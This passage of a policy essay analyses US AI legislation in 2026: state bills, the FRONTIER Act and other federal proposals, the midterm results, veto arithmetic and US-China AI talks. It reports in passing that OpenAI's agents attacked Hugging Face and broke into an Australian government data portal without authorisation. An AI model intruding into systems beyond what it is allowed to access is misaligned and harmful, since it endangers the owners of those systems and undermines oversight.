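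Utah considered a bill with the same computing threshold and the same 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. A Utah House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader calling it "an unfixable bill", and it died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter may not have been the reason, but Utah's Republican senators had an obvious reason to listen to a Republican president. Sponsoring the bill evidently didn't ruin its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, who then challenged a sitting senator in a primary and won with 69.5 percent of the vote.

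In Connecticut, the pressure came from industry. CCIA, a trade group for large technology companies, opposed a broad AI bill in committee and then asked Governor Lamont to veto it, but he signed it. The group has also argued that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, though Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure is based on CCIA's own assumptions.

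Lobbying that succeeds early leaves no bill or vote to count, and the visible fights are the ones where somebody was prepared to resist, so Connecticut and the 99–1 vote don't show that lobbying doesn't work. They do show that governors and legislators under similar pressure acted differently. If the test is whether most people in the same post would have done the same, the answer for American governors seems to be no.

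### From the Hugging Face attack to Congress

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Ten days after the attack ended, House members introduced a bipartisan bill on frontier AI. This looks like the start of a critical juncture, in which an alarming event loosened the constraints that had kept Congress from acting.

But the bill was older than the attack. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, as drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released that 269-page draft on 4 June. Even then it was joining "growing ranks" of AI frameworks in Congress, in the words of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group was already complaining that it did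 too little. (The law firm Crowell & Moring dates the FRONTIER Act itself to June, probably because of the draft.)

The FRONTIER Act would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept independent audits. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In return, companies would face a single set of rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, because the bill as introduced would stop states from adding their own. Saxena reports that it would replace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

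The AI Kill Switch Act, which the California Democrat Ted Lieu plans to push, goes further. It would require companies to keep the technical means to shut their systems down, much as Wiener's vetoed bill would have, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation, which OpenAI's agents showed in July, and the ability to accelerate AI research. If meeting one or two of the criteria were enough, the ban might cover models already on sale, whereas requiring all of them could let developers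 argue for years about each one.

Wiblin, in *The Congress that could decide AI*, thinks that the attack and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did more than almost anything else to build support in Congress. That may be right, but the attack's effect is harder to see in the text of the bills. The FRONTIER Act kept its limits on state laws through August, September and October. Trahan changed them on 19 November, sixteen days after her party won the midterm elections, so that any state law stricter than the federal one would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that her new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The timing suggests that the election influenced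 the bill more than the attack did, though the attack may have helped to shape the election.

Congress was slow. The June draft covered so many subjects that it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its authors split it into eleven bills and sent each to the committee responsible. The Science Committee approved its share in July, but by mid-September nothing had reached the House floor. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said. On 16 September Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, and 106 other Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards.

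On 4 December, exactly six months after the June draft, there was still no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). At 14 points a year, the best score on Epoch's index rises by about 7 points in six months.

By contrast, the executive branch can act within weeks. A scandal over the chief executive of Nvidia and a suspected Chinese agent broke on 29 October, and on 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. Legal authority, rather than how alarming the news was, explains the difference between July and November. Restricting chips needed only an agency willing to act, while new duties for developers need a statute.

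It is too early to call the summer of 2026 a critical juncture. Congress still worked under its normal constraints, and no binding federal law resulted. Historians will probably trace a strong law back to the Hugging Face attack if the next Congress passes one, but otherwise few people will remember the attack as a turning point.

### What voters decided

The midterms of 3 November changed who can pass laws. Published seat counts differ because counting went on for weeks. Wiblin gave the Democrats at least 250 of the 435 House seats, and the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported 258 on 24 November. A win in Tennessee that day brought them to 259, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026) gave the same number on 2 December. Republicans had 173, and three races were open: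 one in Minnesota, where the Democrat led by 324 votes before a recount, and two in Louisiana, with runoffs on 12 December. The final Democratic total should therefore be between 259 and 262. In the Senate, the Democrats and their allies will have 56 seats to the Republicans' 44.

It is uncertain how much of this was about AI. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. But the poll question combined AI with data centres, and someone who is angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills doesn't necessarily care whether METR can read a model's reasoning. The Korea Times attributes the result to high prices, the Iran war and worries about corruption. Wiblin, who strongly wants Congress to act on AI, ranks the issue only fourth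 or fifth among the causes.

A large majority of Americans favor caution on AI, and this view crosses party lines. In September, 64 percent told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Wiblin cites a poll in which four in five wanted to keep safety rules even if this slowed development, including almost 80 percent of Republicans. If public opinion determined policy, the United States would already have a law setting such rules.

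The new members take their seats on 3 January 2027. Until then Republicans control both chambers, and Vedomosti reports that House Republicans hope to pass the summer's AI legislation before the handover. If a bill that weakened state laws passed in December, Democrats could reverse it in 2027 only with Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority. But Republicans are currently short of 60 votes in the Senate, so they would need Democratic help to pass it.

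### Four Republican senators or eleven

Most bills need only a majority in each chamber, but senators can filibuster a bill by debating it indefinitely unless 60 of them vote to stop. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can override the veto with two thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives when everyone votes.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
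|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 28 to 31 of about 175 |

A veto by Trump would raise the number of Republican senators Democrats need from four to eleven, and would also require about thirty House Republicans. The Senate would be harder, since Democrats would need a quarter of its Republicans but only about a sixth of those in the House. Some Democrats would vote no, so the real numbers would be higher.

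Winning the support of four Republican senators seems possible, since Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and John Kennedy have already pushed for action on AI. Winning eleven would be harder. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that also addresses the electricity costs of data centres, but senators who support cheaper power may not want auditors at Anthropic.

The filibuster rests on the Senate's own rules, so a majority of senators could abolish it. It is a structural factor for any one senator, but 51 senators together can choose whether to keep it. Abolishing it wouldn't help against a veto, because the veto power comes from the Constitution.

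Wiblin lists several things Congress can do while a veto is likely. It can pass measures with enough support to override one, possibly including whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports. Senators can refuse to confirm officials whose views on AI they reject. Committees can call company staff to testify under oath, and he would like them to ask what experiments OpenAI ran before claiming that looped transformers did little harm to monitorability. Hearings don't need the president's signature, and they could reveal facts that now stay inside the companies.

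Congress can also attach AI provisions to a bill the government can hardly do without, such as the annual defence bill. Members of both parties were trying to add chip export limits to this year's defence bill. Such bills are politically difficult for presidents to veto, though Trump vetoed one in December 2020. Congress overrode him within days, with 81 votes in the Senate and 322 in the House.

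None of this would slow AI development, though Wiblin thinks a slowdown is necessary. He expects that only another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack would change Trump's mind or produce a veto-proof majority for one.

Trump's position has moved a little, at least in words. In September he and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, under which companies have internal and outside auditors assess their safety. Associated Press notes that it is voluntary and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". After meeting Xi Jinping in November, he told a Fox News correspondent that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports the remark. At the same summit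 he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI.)

He might sign a bill built around his March framework. It covers children, electricity prices, copyright, censorship and education, so a law that followed it closely could pass easily but do little for the oversight of frontier models. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the framework, but that they would then find it hard to convince their voters.

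### Talks with China

Liccardo says the argument he hears against safety rules is competition with China. But the US and Chinese governments have started to discuss restraint with each other, which they would have little reason to do if competition left them no choice. They have made few binding commitments so far.

U.S. and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit later that month, the two countries agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November, while the White House said it would take place by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

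Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA notes that none of the written statements from the meeting mention this. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had reached a similar but narrower understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two American presidents with nearly opposite AI policies reached much the same understanding with Xi, which suggests a shared interest that doesn't depend much on who is in office.

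The officials' dialogue was separate from the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen. Taiwan's United Daily News gave its date as 27 November and said Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led the first round. On 24 November, an article in Caixin by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri described the meeting as upcoming and argued that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. It isn't clear whether the meeting took place. The leaders' conversation met the November deadline only if a summit counts as the exchange they had promised.

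Rivalry seems to limit what the two governments will agree to more than it limits their willingness to talk. In an interview with CNBC, Bessent praised the agreement but also said that the United States "must stay ahead" and called Chinese models dangerous. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

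An incident channel is more modest but might still be valuable. If AI agents from one country broke into the other's power grid, as OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government data portal, it's unclear how the first government could assure the second that the attack wasn't deliberate. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche raising this problem. The investor Stephen Wu asks in the same article whether a stolen model or an AI-caused market crash would count as an incident, and who the contacts would be on each side. Officials can settle both points without a treaty, a vote in Congress or a slowdown in AI development.
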